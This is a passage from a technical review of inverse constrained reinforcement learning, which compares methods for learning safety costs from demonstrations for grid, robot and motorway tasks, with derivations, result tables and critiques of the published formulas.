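As before, J_c is a policy's expected cost and π_E is the expert's policy. The second step chooses the cost function that makes the lowest expected cost among past policies as high as possible while keeping the expert within budget. Since the budget limits only the expert's average cost, demonstrations that enter a forbidden cell by bad luck no longer force its cost to zero. With a budget of 1, the cell can have a cost of 1 even if 20 of 100 demonstrations spend a step in it, because the expert's average cost is then at most 0.2.

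Gaurav and colleagues prove that this loop ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert's, provided that there are finitely many policies and no other policy earns the same expected reward. This result guarantees little about the cost. The proof works with a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the expert's cost equals the budget and any policy that earns more exceeds it. This cost limits how much reward the agent may earn but contains no information about danger.

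The practical algorithm also drops the guarantee. Finding the lowest-cost policy inside a maximisation is difficult, so the algorithm instead raises the average cost of a mixture of all past policies. This keeps earlier policies in the comparison. If the learner compared the expert only with the latest policy, it could raise the cost of one bad route while the cost of an earlier one fell again. Without the mixture or any reweighting, training on one grid diverged and cycled.

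Past policies that resemble the expert cause the same kind of conflicting updates that Peng and Billard criticised. Gaurav and colleagues therefore fit a density model to the expert's state-action pairs and give more weight to policies and trajectories that are unlikely under the model. This reweighting improved results only slightly. They also replace the adjustable Lagrange multiplier in the cost update with a fixed penalty for putting the expert over budget, because the multiplier oscillated in their tests.

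The table gives the mean squared error between the learned and true constraints, averaged over five training runs. The cart-pole tasks involve balancing a pole on a moving cart.

| Task | Gaurav and colleagues | Anwar and colleagues | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 grid, version A | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 7×7 grid, version B | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Cart-pole, move right | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
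| Cart-pole, stay off the middle | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Ant | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The new method had the lowest error on every task, although Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that Anwar and colleagues' method may need more careful tuning for each constraint. A more accurate cost did not always produce a better policy. On the half-cheetah, Anwar and colleagues' method matched the expert's state visits more closely, even though its error was much larger.

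These tasks have deterministic dynamics in their standard form, so they do not test the case for which soft constraints are most useful. A further experiment made version A of the grid slippery:

| Chance of slipping | Error of the learned constraint | Distance from the expert's visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.29 |

A small amount of random slipping improved the learned constraint. Gaurav and colleagues attribute this to the extra states the agent visits by accident, which give the learner more to compare. At a slip probability of 0.5, the demonstrations were so noisy that this benefit disappeared. The match with the expert's behaviour got worse as slipping increased, even where the constraint improved. These results come from only one small grid.

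The budget is a new source of overfitting. Doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the constraint unchanged, but the cost network's output lies between 0 and 1, so the cost cannot grow to match a larger budget. The learner instead uses up the extra budget by marking more places as costly, including places the expert visits. When Gaurav and colleagues raised the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 on the two grids, the learned cost covered more state-action pairs and its error increased.

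They also learned a constraint from about 100 trajectories in the German motorway recordings. The learned gap, measured between the centres of the cars, was 60–80 metres at 20 m/s and 125–150 metres near 40 m/s, or roughly three to four seconds at both speeds. A gap that grows with speed is reasonable, but the method may have learned the distance drivers usually keep, which could be much more than they need.

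### Limiting how often a run exceeds its budget

An average budget can hide rare and severe violations because many low-cost runs offset a few high-cost ones, as in the earlier example with a budget of 25.

Gaurav (2025), in *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, a doctoral thesis, replaces the average with a limit on how often a run may exceed its budget. With C(τ) for the total cost of a run, the constraint is

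P(C(τ) ≤ d) ≥ δ

At δ = 0.9, at least 90% of runs must stay within budget, and at δ = 1 the constraint is hard. Gaurav offers two ways to learn the probabilistic constraint. One reuses the soft-constraint method with a smaller average budget. If costs are never negative, P(C > d) is at most E[C]/d by Markov's inequality, so an average cost of at most d(1 − δ) guarantees that the constraint holds.

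This can be very strict. To keep 90% of runs within 3 units, the average would have to be at most 0.3. A policy that uses exactly 2 units every time never exceeds the limit, but it fails this test because its average is 2. As δ approaches 1, the average budget approaches zero. On a grid where some runs began inside the forbidden region, the soft-constraint method could not recover a suitable constraint with the reduced budget.

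The other approach works with the probability directly. It still alternates between updating the policy and updating the cost, but the policy must now stay within budget in a share δ of its runs. The cost update makes past policies exceed the budget as often as possible while the expert still meets the same standard. Each run is either within budget or over it, and this abrupt step has no useful gradient, so Gaurav replaces it with a smooth curve.

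The table compares the two approaches. The last two columns give the share of runs within budget.

| Task | Error, reduced average budget | Error, direct method | Required share δ | Share, reduced average budget | Share, direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.08 | 0.07 | 60% | 86% | 72% |
| Cart-pole | 0.33 | 0.17 | 70% | 95% | 71% |
| Ant | 0.02 | 0.13 | 70% | 85% | 72% |
| Half-cheetah | 0.16 | 0.08 | 50% | 72% | 61% |

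As expected from Markov's inequality, the reduced budget made policies more cautious than necessary. The direct method came closer to the required share and learned a more accurate constraint on three of the four tasks. But these results are averages over five training runs, and on the ant task the direct method's share had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so at least one run must have missed the 70% target. The shares are also measured with the learned cost, so a policy can meet the target and still break the true constraint more often than the target allows.

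Gaurav also ran Xu and Liu's uncertainty-aware method, which met the required share only on the cart-pole task. He points out that the comparison is not quite fair, because Xu and Liu designed the method for a different measure, conditional value at risk. This is the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%.

That measure accounts for the severity of violations, whereas a probabilistic constraint limits only their frequency. With δ = 0.9, one run in ten may exceed the budget by any amount, so a policy that uses 2 units in nine runs and 1,000 in the tenth is acceptable. An average budget limits frequency and severity only in combination.

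No choice of measure helps with an event missing from the demonstrations. If a careful expert has a serious accident once in 1,000 trips, there is a 90% chance that 100 recorded trips will include none. Even 299 trips without an accident only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Someone also has to choose δ and d in advance, since Gaurav's method does not infer the expert's risk tolerance from the data.

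### Noisy and partly observed demonstrations

Recordings of perfect driving can still contain errors. Suppose a driver keeps a gap of exactly 20 metres and the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of half a metre. About half the recorded gaps will be under 20 metres, and the smallest of 1,000 independent readings will typically be around 18.4. A learner that treats every reading as exact would classify 18.4 metres as safe, and more data would lower its estimate further. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) models errors of this kind as Gaussian noise on the recorded states and inputs, independent from one time step to the next.

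The demonstrator's sensors can also be noisy. *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations* (Chiu, Zhang and Chou, 2025) studies a demonstrator who sees only part of the state, through noisy measurements, while random disturbances act on the vehicle. The demonstrator plans a path and a feedback rule for correcting deviations from it, which together must keep the vehicle safe under the worst possible disturbances and sensor errors.

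The planned path therefore has to stay some distance away from an obstacle. A learner that ignores the noise may take the edge of this safety margin for the edge of the obstacle, as in the earlier example of a person who walks half a metre away from a table. Chiu and colleagues recover the margin from the feedback rule:

1. Record many runs that use the same plan and feedback rule but meet different disturbances.
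2. Subtract one run from the next. The plan cancels out, so the remaining differences show how the controls respond to the measurements, and a least-squares fit gives the feedback rule.
3. Use the rule and the known dynamics to work out the planned path.
4. Find every setting of the constraint's parameters under which this plan would be locally optimal.
5. Call a new plan safe only if it is safe under all of those settings.

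Randomness is useful here because if every run were identical, the differences in the second step would all be zero and the method could not recover the feedback rule. The method needs one more run than there are measured values in a single run, so for two position coordinates at 21 time steps it needs 43 runs.

Chiu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the plan and feedback rule exactly when the dynamics are linear and the recordings are varied enough, and that every plan it classifies as safe is safe. If transmission introduces errors into the data, the error in the recovered plan and rule grows at most in proportion to them. In simulations with 100 runs each, the method recovered obstacles for several vehicles, including a quadcopter with 12 state variables. An earlier method designed for noise-free, fully observed paths got the obstacle wrong.

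The guarantees require the learner to know the dynamics, the expert's objective, the general form of the constraint and a firm limit on the size of every disturbance. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so no plan could be safe against all of it. The proof of exact recovery does not apply to nonlinear dynamics, although Chiu and colleagues found only small errors in simulation when they had enough runs.

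## Can one algorithm meet all three requirements?

McPherson and colleagues' method handles random outcomes, but it needs a list of states. Baert and colleagues note in their 2023 preprint that its running time grows with the cube of the number of states. Anwar and colleagues' neural method doesn't need a list, but its model of the expert assumes that every action has a fixed outcome. Baert and colleagues designed maximum causal entropy ICRL (MCE-ICRL) to combine the strengths of both methods.

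Baert and colleagues argue that one algorithm meets all three requirements. Its entropy bonus is meant to prevent overfitting, and its policy gradient lets it scale to continuous states. They say it also suits random dynamics because the entropy is causal, meaning that it leaves out the environment's randomness.

### From matched features to a cost

The method starts from a problem that doesn't mention a cost:

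maximise over π: E_π[R(τ) + βH(τ)] subject to |E_D[φ(τ)] − E_π[φ(τ)]| ≤ α

R(τ) is a trajectory's discounted reward, H(τ) is its discounted causal entropy, and β is the weight on the entropy. φ(τ) is the discounted sum of the features along the trajectory. (φ stands for features here, as in the first section, not feasibility.) E_D averages over the demonstrations and E_π over runs of the nominal policy. The condition applies to each feature separately, so if one feature marks tailgating, the policy's expected amount of tailgating must be within α of the experts'.

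The cost appears when we turn the condition into a penalty, with one Lagrange multiplier per feature. Baert and colleagues print the result as

L(π, λ) = E_π[R(τ) + βH(τ)] + λ · (E_D[φ(τ)] − E_π[φ(τ)] − α)

While λ is fixed, the policy has no influence on the terms λ · E_D[φ(τ)] and λ · α. It therefore only has to maximise

E_π[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · φ(sₜ, aₜ))] + β E_π[H(τ)]

This is ordinary RL with an entropy bonus, except that the learned cost, c(s, a) = λ · φ(s, a), is subtracted from the reward at every step.

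The best policy for a given cost has the soft form from the previous section. In each state, it maximises Σ π(a) [Q(a) − β log π(a)] over probabilities that add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives log π(a) = Q(a)/β + constant.

With α = 0, the penalty term equals the expert's cost minus the policy's cost, the same difference used in Kim and colleagues' two-player game. MCE-ICRL departs from that game mainly by absorbing the penalty weight into the cost and rewarding entropy explicitly.

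### The training loop

1. Train a policy on the reward alone.
2. Pre-train the feature network as an autoencoder, using that policy's data and the demonstrations. An encoder turns each state-action pair into a list of features, a decoder tries to reconstruct the pair from the list, and training reduces the reconstruction error.
3. Train the policy with PPO on the reward minus the current cost, plus the entropy bonus.
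4. Sample trajectories from the policy, compare their features with the expert's, and update the multipliers.
5. Update the feature network and return to step 3. Baert and colleagues ran between 20 and 200 rounds, depending on the task.

In step 3, the entropy changes each action's weight in the policy gradient to Q(s, a) − β log π(a | s) − V(s). An action with a 1% probability gets a bonus of 4.6β, while one with a 90% probability gets 0.1β, so the policy keeps trying alternatives. V(s) replaces a term in the derivation that is the same for every action in a state. Baert and colleagues prove that any function of the state can replace this term without changing the average gradient, and they use V(s) because it reduces the sampling noise.

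Step 4 moves each multiplier against the gradient of L and resets negative values to zero. With learning rate η, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η (E_π[φ] − E_D[φ] + α))

Suppose a driving policy has four features, each counting discounted time steps. All the multipliers start at 1, as in the experiments, and η is 0.1.

| Feature | Expert | Policy | New λ, α = 0 | New λ, α = 1 | New λ, α = 1 with its sign reversed |
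|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating | 0 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Changing lanes | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Braking | 5 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Using the right-hand lane | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 0, the cost of tailgating rises. The right-hand lane would get a multiplier of −0.2, which the method resets to zero. The experts brake more than the policy does, but braking still has a cost of 0.7 per step because a starting value of 1 gives everything a cost. Later updates have to remove that cost.

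In most of the experiments, the learning rate for the multipliers λ was 0.0001. The features lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no feature expectation can exceed 100, and one plain gradient step can change a multiplier by at most 0.01. With one step per round, as the preprint describes, a multiplier could change by at most 0.3 over the half-cheetah's 30 rounds, so most of the learning probably happens in the feature network.

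That network's gradient is λ · (E_D[∇φ] − E_π[∇φ]), so its update lowers the features of demonstrated behaviour and raises those of the policy's behaviour. These changes conflict where the expert and the policy visit the same states, the problem Peng and Billard found in Anwar and colleagues' method. Also, when a feature's multiplier reaches zero, training on that feature stops until the multiplier rises again.

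### A budget with the wrong sign

The printed Lagrangian doesn't quite match the printed problem. The absolute value requires the policy to stay within α of the expert's amount of each feature, whether above or below, but the Lagrangian penalises only the excess. In our example, a two-sided version would reward the policy for using the right-hand lane more, whereas in the printed version the multiplier drops to zero.

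A one-sided condition makes sense because a safety cost should never be negative. But under this condition, setting α to zero only prevents the policy's feature expectations from exceeding the expert's. It does not make the two equal, although Baert and colleagues say it does.

The sign of α is a more serious problem. Minimising over λ penalises the policy whenever E_π[φ] is greater than E_D[φ] − α. A positive α is meant to add tolerance, but it tightens the condition by requiring the policy to have less of every feature than the experts. In the table, the experts and the policy change lanes equally often, yet α = 1 raises the cost of changing lanes. The experts never tailgate, so the policy would have to tailgate a negative amount, which is impossible, and the multiplier would rise forever. Replacing −α with +α in the Lagrangian fixes this, as in the last column.

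The 2023 preprint has the same Lagrangian but a different condition, E_D[φ] − E_π[φ] ≤ α. This condition requires the policy's expected value for each feature to be at most α below the expert's, whereas the Lagrangian penalises the policy for higher values.

None of this affects the published results, because every experiment set α to zero. It matters for future work because Baert and colleagues suggest using a larger α to accommodate imperfect experts, and with the printed formulas, a larger α would make the learned cost stricter.

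The paper also describes α = 0 as a hard constraint, but it uses α in two ways. In the ordinary constrained problem, α limits the policy's total cost, so α = 0 allows no costly steps. In the matching condition, α limits how far the policy's cost may exceed the expert's, so α = 0 still allows as much cost as the expert incurs. If bad luck takes careful experts into a forbidden cell an average of 0.2 times per run, the policy may enter it that often too. The matching condition therefore allows for unlucky experts, but it is not a hard constraint.

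### What the proofs cover

Baert and colleagues prove convergence in three steps for the tabular case, where states and actions fit in a table and the features are fixed. First, for a fixed cost, repeatedly evaluating and improving the policy leads to the best policy, provided there are finitely many actions. Second, finding the multipliers is a convex problem, because L is linear in λ for any one policy and the maximum of linear functions is convex. (The word "concave" in the paper's proof must be a slip.) Third, they use a textbook theorem on stochastic approximation to show that alternating the two updates converges to a local optimum if the policy adapts on a faster timescale than the multipliers.

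Learning the features makes the problem non-convex, because the cost is then a product of two unknowns. For example, λφ is 0 both at λ = 0, φ = 2 and at λ = 2, φ = 0, but it is 1 halfway between them, where a convex function could be at most 0. Gradient descent can therefore reach different solutions depending on how the feature network is initialized.

The theorem also requires learning rates that shrink in a particular way, whereas the rate listed for λ in the experiments is constant. The experiments are still consistent with the idea behind this requirement, since the half-cheetah's policy gets up to about 31,000 gradient steps per round.

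Even in the tabular case, the multipliers may not converge. The policy's randomness pushes MCE-ICRL towards the trivial solution, as it does in Kim and colleagues' game. If each grid cell has its own feature and α is zero, every exact update raises the cost of any reachable cell that no expert entered. The convex function then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as λ grows. In practice, the algorithm avoids this because it stops after a limited number of rounds and updates from samples, which may not include rare visits.

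### Does the entropy term prevent overfitting?

Baert and colleagues argue that a higher entropy weight β makes the policy less biased between paths with the same total reward, so the cost has to forbid fewer state-action pairs to match the expert. This works when the experts use both paths. Suppose half of them go left round an obstacle and half go right, for the same reward. Without entropy, the learner might train a policy that always goes left. That policy would visit the left-hand path once per run, while the experts visit it 0.5 times on average, so the update would raise the cost of a path that half the experts took. An entropy bonus avoids this false cost by making the policy take each path half the time.

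For a safe path that no expert took, entropy has the opposite effect. In the three-by-five grid, once the learned costs are high enough to keep the policy out of the dangerous cells, the expert's route has a value of −6 and the harmless route through the fifth row has a value of −8. Counting only these two routes, the policy takes the fifth row with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2/β)), which is 12% at β = 1, 1.8% at β = 0.5 and about two in a billion at β = 0.1. The false cost on the fifth row therefore builds up quickly when β is large and hardly at all when β is small.

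*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a formal argument for maximising entropy. If an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the distribution with the highest entropy minimises the expected log loss. This guarantee covers worst-case prediction of behaviour, but it doesn't limit the number of safe states that a learned cost forbids. MCE-ICRL also weakens the guarantee by adding the entropy to a much larger reward.

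Baert and colleagues used β = 0.0001 for the robots and the motorway, and 0.00001 for most of the grid results. At β = 0.0001, the exact soft policy would choose the best action about 22,000 times as often as one worth 0.001 less. An entropy bonus this small makes the policy mix only actions of almost equal value. If β matters in the experiments, it is probably because the bonus affects how much the policy explores during training.

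It does matter on some robots. Each cell below gives the average reward, followed by the share of time steps in which the robot broke the hidden constraint, over ten training runs.

| Robot | β = 0.00001 | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | No pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,985; 0% | 7,338; 0% | 6,057; 0% | 6,228; 0% | 7,131; 0% |
| Half-cheetah | 3,895; 0% | 4,085; 0% | 3,499; 0.2% | 2,377; 2.4% | 3,609; 0% |
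| Swimmer | 177; 33% | 257; 0.2% | 253; 12% | 192; 11% | 165; 22% |
| Walker | 1,647; 0% | 1,858; 0% | 1,746; 0% | 1,732; 0% | 1,656; 0% |
| Pendulum | 27; 22% | 26; 11% | 32; 12% | 29; 17% | 21; 23% |

The swimmer is by far the most sensitive to β. As β grows, its violation rate falls from 33% to 0.2% and then climbs back to 11%. The ant and the walker don't break their constraints at any setting, so β only affects their reward. The half-cheetah's drop from 4,085 to 2,377 is about twice its standard error, while the difference between its two smallest β values is well within the noise. The pendulum's violation rate is at least 11% at every setting.

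Baert and colleagues attribute the poor results at low β to overfitting and those at high β to excessive randomness. Excessive randomness is a plausible explanation. Overfitting fits the lower rewards, but it doesn't explain the swimmer's violations very well. A cost that overfits forbids too much, which should make a policy overcautious, yet the swimmer broke the true constraint on a third of its steps. A policy that stopped exploring too early, or a cost that missed the real boundary, would explain the violations better.

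A direct test of overfitting would be to learn the cost from some of the demonstrations and check whether it penalises the others. Baert and colleagues don't report such a test or vary the number of demonstrations, which was between 10 and 50 depending on the task. Testing on held-out demonstrations would also help users choose β. The table compares settings by how often the policy broke the true constraint, which users can't measure if they still need to learn that constraint.

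Baert and colleagues suggest tuning β automatically. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) shows how this can work in a method that imitates safe experts without learning a cost. The algorithm raises the entropy weight when the policy's entropy is below a target and lowers it when the entropy is above. The target is 0.4 log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions, so with four actions it is 0.55, compared with a maximum entropy of 1.39. Automatic tuning removes the need for a different weight for each scale of reward. But someone still has to choose the target, and the learned constraints can still be wrong even when the policy has the right amount of randomness.

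The last column of the table gives results without autoencoder pre-training, presumably at the default β of 0.0001. Baert and colleagues conclude that pre-training clearly increases the reward. All five averages are higher with it, but only the walker's gain is more than twice its standard error. The drop in violations, from 22% to 0.2% for the swimmer and from 23% to 11% for the pendulum, is stronger evidence that pre-training helps.

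### Random grids

Among the experiments, only the motorway task combines continuous states with random dynamics. The grid has random outcomes but few cells, and the robots have continuous states but deterministic dynamics.

In the grid, the agent has up to 200 steps to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal. With a set probability, the agent lands in a random neighbouring cell regardless of the move it chose. Baert and colleagues raised this probability from 0 to 0.5 and averaged five training runs at each level.

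They compared MCE-ICRL with four other methods. Three are the adversarial method, Anwar and colleagues' method and the variational method from the benchmark. The fourth, by Chou and colleagues, samples trajectories that reach the goal and earn at least as much reward as the expert's, treats them as unsafe, and solves an integer program to find constraints that rule them out.

As randomness increased, MCE-ICRL lost a little reward and broke the constraint slightly more often. Anwar and colleagues' method and the variational method did about as well when randomness was low but failed when it was higher. The adversarial method always had the highest reward and the most violations. Chou and colleagues' method recovered the true constraints perfectly when moves were reliable, but not consistently once moves became random. Lowering its reward threshold to admit less successful trajectories reduced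 violations, but took so much computation that Baert and colleagues left the method out of the later experiments.

Baert and colleagues attribute the failure of the two maximum entropy methods to non-causal entropy, which favours especially unpredictable actions. But this grid has hardly any such actions, because away from the edges every move succeeds with the same probability and otherwise leads to a random neighbour. The failure may be due to another difference between the older methods and MCE-ICRL, such as the form of the cost or the way they reuse old trajectories. An experiment that changed only the type of entropy would show whether it is the cause, but the paper's ablations cover only β and pre-training.

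An earlier result also suggests that non-causal methods can tolerate some randomness. In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the robots' movements and found that existing methods generally coped until the noise reached a threshold, such as a standard deviation of 0.1. Moderate noise reduced violations for two methods because it led them to learn stricter constraints. This noise was also the same for every action, so it didn't affect which actions non-causal entropy favors. A fair test would include some actions with much less predictable outcomes than others, such as overtaking on ice compared with staying in lane.

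### Robots and motorways

Baert and colleagues averaged ten training runs per method on each of the five robots. MCE-ICRL earned more reward with fewer violations than the other three methods on the half-cheetah, the walker and the pendulum. On the swimmer, it had the fewest violations, but the adversarial method earned more reward. On the ant, all the methods performed about equally well. These results support the claim that MCE-ICRL scales to continuous states, although it often performed worse than the expert.

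However, the constraints are the benchmark's simple position limits, and the reward is higher on the forbidden side. An unconstrained policy therefore goes straight to the forbidden side, and its data differ clearly from the expert's. Baert and colleagues call for benchmarks with more intricate constraints, such as rules that depend on several objects or on a sequence of events. A cost that depends only on the current state and action could not express a rule like "do not overtake after passing the sign" unless the state recorded that the car had passed the sign.

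The experts also made the learner's task easier, because they were policies that Baert and colleagues had trained with the true constraint and so optimised exactly the reward that the learner assumed. The experiments do not include careless experts or experts with other preferences.

On the motorway, MCE-ICRL beat the three other methods by a large margin under both the speed limit and the minimum gap, again over ten runs. Baert and colleagues say this is unsurprising because traffic is so random, with unpredictable drivers and experts who have different preferences. But the benchmark replays the other cars from recordings, so the randomness comes mainly from which recording the learner gets and from what it cannot see. The demonstrations came from a trained policy, so differences between human drivers did not affect them.

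In the speed task, some recordings begin with the limit already broken. The plotted violation rates for the expert and the different β values lie roughly between 8% and 14% of time steps. The motorway result is the best evidence that MCE-ICRL can handle continuous states and uncertain outcomes at once, but it doesn't show that causal entropy is the reason.

### How later work ranks the method

Later papers tend to leave MCE-ICRL out of their comparisons. Subramanian and colleagues could have tested it in 2024, since they cite the 2023 preprint and their noisy robot tasks combine continuous states with random outcomes. But their four baselines are a plain classifier and the three neural methods that Baert and colleagues beat. Zhang and colleagues chose methods that learn from existing data, whereas MCE-ICRL needs a simulator.

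In their survey, Liu and colleagues rewrite the cost in MCE-ICRL as −log φ, where φ is the feasibility of an action. This cost has no upper limit, whereas each feature in the original can add at most λᵢ to the cost of a step. Implementing the survey's formulas therefore produces a different algorithm from the one that Baert and colleagues tested.

A newer comparison raises doubts about how much it means to beat the older methods. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, used four harder simulated tasks with 40 human demonstrations each. In one of them, a small robot has to reach a goal among several obstacles. The human demonstrators had a safety cost of zero. The variational method's policy had a cost of 63, and so did Anwar and colleagues' method under one of two settings. PPO with no constraint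 at all had costs of 57 and 61 under the corresponding settings, so learning a constraint had brought no improvement. (Under the other setting, Anwar and colleagues' method averaged 43, but its reward was below zero and its cost varied enormously between runs.)

The variational method did much better on another task, where the robot only had to stay within a boundary, and cut the cost from 409 to 5. A boundary is much more like the position limits on which Baert and colleagues tested MCE-ICRL than obstacles are. Papadopoulos and Vouros didn't include MCE-ICRL, so we don't know whether its advantage over the older methods would carry over to a course with obstacles.

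## Can a cost be learned without collecting unsafe behaviour?

The nested loop finds a dangerous state by training a policy that enters it. On the three-by-five grid with finite penalties, six policies in a row crossed a dangerous cell before the expert's route became the best, and each policy took many practice runs to train. On a real road, those runs would include collisions. Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) argue in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* that such unlimited sampling is infeasible wherever collecting data is dangerous and expensive.

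A simulator makes the collisions harmless, but it has to be accurate in states that experts never visit. Suppose a simulated road has better grip than the real one. The simulated car gains time by taking a bend at 30 m/s, while real drivers slow down to 20 m/s. The learner then infers a rule against going faster, although the drivers slowed down only because the real road has less grip. If the simulated grip is too poor, the car gains nothing by going fast, and the learner misses a real speed limit.

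### Better routes that the expert did not take

Inverse optimal control uses a mathematical model of how a system moves to calculate what a demonstrator was optimising, instead of finding it by trial and error. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) applied this idea to unknown constraints in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. Their learner is given the reward, the dynamics, the limits on the controls, and each task's start and goal. They write the reward as a task cost to minimise, which only reverses its sign. If a demonstration is optimal, any other physically possible trajectory that reaches the same goal with more reward must break the unknown constraint, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. The learner can calculate these trajectories from the model, so nobody has to carry them out.

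The method works as follows:

1. Start from a demonstration and treat the whole trajectory as one point in a space of trajectories.
2. Pick a random direction and move a random distance along it, staying among the possible trajectories that earn more than the demonstration. Repeating this "hit-and-run" step eventually samples all of them evenly.
3. Divide the states into cells and give each cell a 0 for safe or a 1 for unsafe. The cells on a demonstration must all be 0, and the cells on each sampled trajectory must add up to at least 1.
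4. Use an integer program to find an assignment that meets these conditions. A cell is certainly unsafe if no valid assignment remains when it is set to 0.

A long sampled trajectory is weak evidence of which cells are unsafe. If it passes through ten cells of unknown status, we learn only that at least one is unsafe, which rules out one of 1,024 possible combinations. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample short pieces and hold the rest of the demonstration fixed. If only one unknown cell remains on the trajectory, that cell must be unsafe.

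Researchers counted how many sets of forbidden cells remain consistent with the demonstrations on a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration, all 2²⁵ sets, or about 34 million, are possible.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations | Sets that also rule out the better trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
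| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in two cells. At least one of the two is unsafe, but no better trajectory passes through just one of them, so more demonstrations would not help distinguish the sets.

Larger problems have the same limit. If the system moves at most Δx per step, Chou and colleagues prove that the learner can be certain only about the outermost Δx of a forbidden region. A trajectory that goes deeper has to cross this layer first, and that crossing is enough to explain why the trajectory is unsafe. Parts of the layer can stay uncertain too. For example, when the reward only favours short paths, the learner can't be certain about a single cell in the middle of a long straight edge, because no shortcut crosses only that cell.

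The argument also assumes that the expert finds the best route overall. In an experiment with human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its task cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's. The assumed probability that a trajectory was unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0 as its cost rose from 90% to 100% of the demonstration's. The error was still the highest in any of their experiments.

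### Contact with an unseen limit

Better trajectories are hard to sample when the dynamics are complicated. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, avoid sampling by using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best point of a constrained problem under mild assumptions. Let g(x) be negative where x is safe, zero at the limit and positive where x is unsafe. For a reward R(x), the conditions are

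∇R(x) = λ∇g(x), λ ≥ 0, g(x) ≤ 0, λg(x) = 0

Suppose a driver's reward for a speed v is −(v − 40)², but the recording shows a steady 30 m/s. The slope of the reward at 30 is −2(30 − 40) = 20, so going slightly faster would have increased the reward. If the unknown rule is a speed limit θ, then g(v) = v − θ, which has a slope of 1, and the first condition gives λ = 20. Since λ is not zero, the last condition requires g to be zero, so the limit is exactly 30 m/s. This finds the limit from one safe recording, without any example of speeding. If the driver had chosen 40 m/s, the slope would be zero and we could infer only that the limit is at least 40 m/s.

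For a whole trajectory, the first condition gains a term for each time step, because the next state has to follow from the current state and action. These terms contain the slopes of the dynamics, so learning the cost requires knowing how a small change in steering or braking would alter the next state. It doesn't require simulating a complete unsafe run.

Chou and colleagues search for constraint parameters that make every demonstration satisfy the conditions. They can estimate unknown reward parameters at the same time. If the demonstrations are imperfect, they minimise the mismatch instead of requiring it to be zero. An engineer can then check whether a given state is safe under every solution, unsafe under every solution or undecided. They tested the method on systems that included a quadrotor and a robot arm with seven joints.

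The KKT conditions compare a path only with small changes to it. If a driver passes a building on the left when the right-hand route is shorter, the 2018 method infers that something blocks the right. The 2020 method does not, so it avoids a false constraint if the driver didn't know the shortcut, but it misses a real obstacle on the right that the driver's path never touches.

Both the 2020 method and the extension by Chiu and colleagues to random disturbances and noisy sensors assume known dynamics. That is reasonable for a robot arm whose manufacturer supplies the equations, but for a car among human drivers, someone would first have to model the drivers.

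### Learning from existing recordings

Offline ICRL uses recorded transitions instead of known equations or a simulator. Quan and colleagues' method, ICSDICE, belongs to a family of methods that estimate how a different policy would behave by reweighting existing data. Suppose 20% of the recorded steps involve tailgating. To estimate the reward of a policy that would tailgate half the time, one can count each tailgating step 2.5 times and every other step 0.625 times.

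ICSDICE searches for weightings that would yield more reward than the expert receives. Quan and colleagues call these superior distributions, and the method uses them to identify what the constraint must forbid. It also encourages sparse constraints, so that fewer states and actions receive a cost.

But no weighting can add behaviour that nobody recorded. If the data contain no tailgating, ICSDICE cannot learn that tailgating earns a higher reward. It therefore needs a second dataset from less careful agents as well as the expert's. In the robot benchmark from this work, which Zhang and colleagues reuse, the expert dataset has 50,000 steps and the second has 200,000. Between 23% and 74% of the steps in the second dataset break the hidden constraint, depending on the robot. ICSDICE causes no new violations while learning, but it depends on data that already contain many.

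Some fields already have records of unsafe behaviour, such as accidents or failed machine runs. Burnwal, Bhatt and colleagues use such records directly in OSIL, a method that learns a cost from trajectories marked as "non-preferred". OSIL doesn't need rewards or a cost label for each step, but someone has to identify the bad trajectories.

### Imagined violations

Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, learns the cost from expert data alone. It is the loop-free method from the section on continuous states. It makes 64 noisy versions of each 24-step stretch of the expert's actions, runs them in a learned dynamics model, and treats those that earn more reward than the expert as violations. It also applies approximate optimality conditions, a form of the KKT conditions, to the demonstrations.

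Without the estimate of future reward in this comparison, a car that sped towards a traffic jam would look better than the expert for a few seconds. The expert's actions also go through the model, so an error that affects both versions should partly cancel out.

A noisy version can be treated as a violation if it earns more than the expert, counting the best reward the agent could still safely collect afterwards. If it broke no constraint, following it and then continuing safely would be a permitted trajectory that beats the expert's, which is impossible if the expert's is the best permitted one. On the three-by-five grid, two steps to the right reach the goal for a total of 0, compared with the expert's −6, so they must include a violation.

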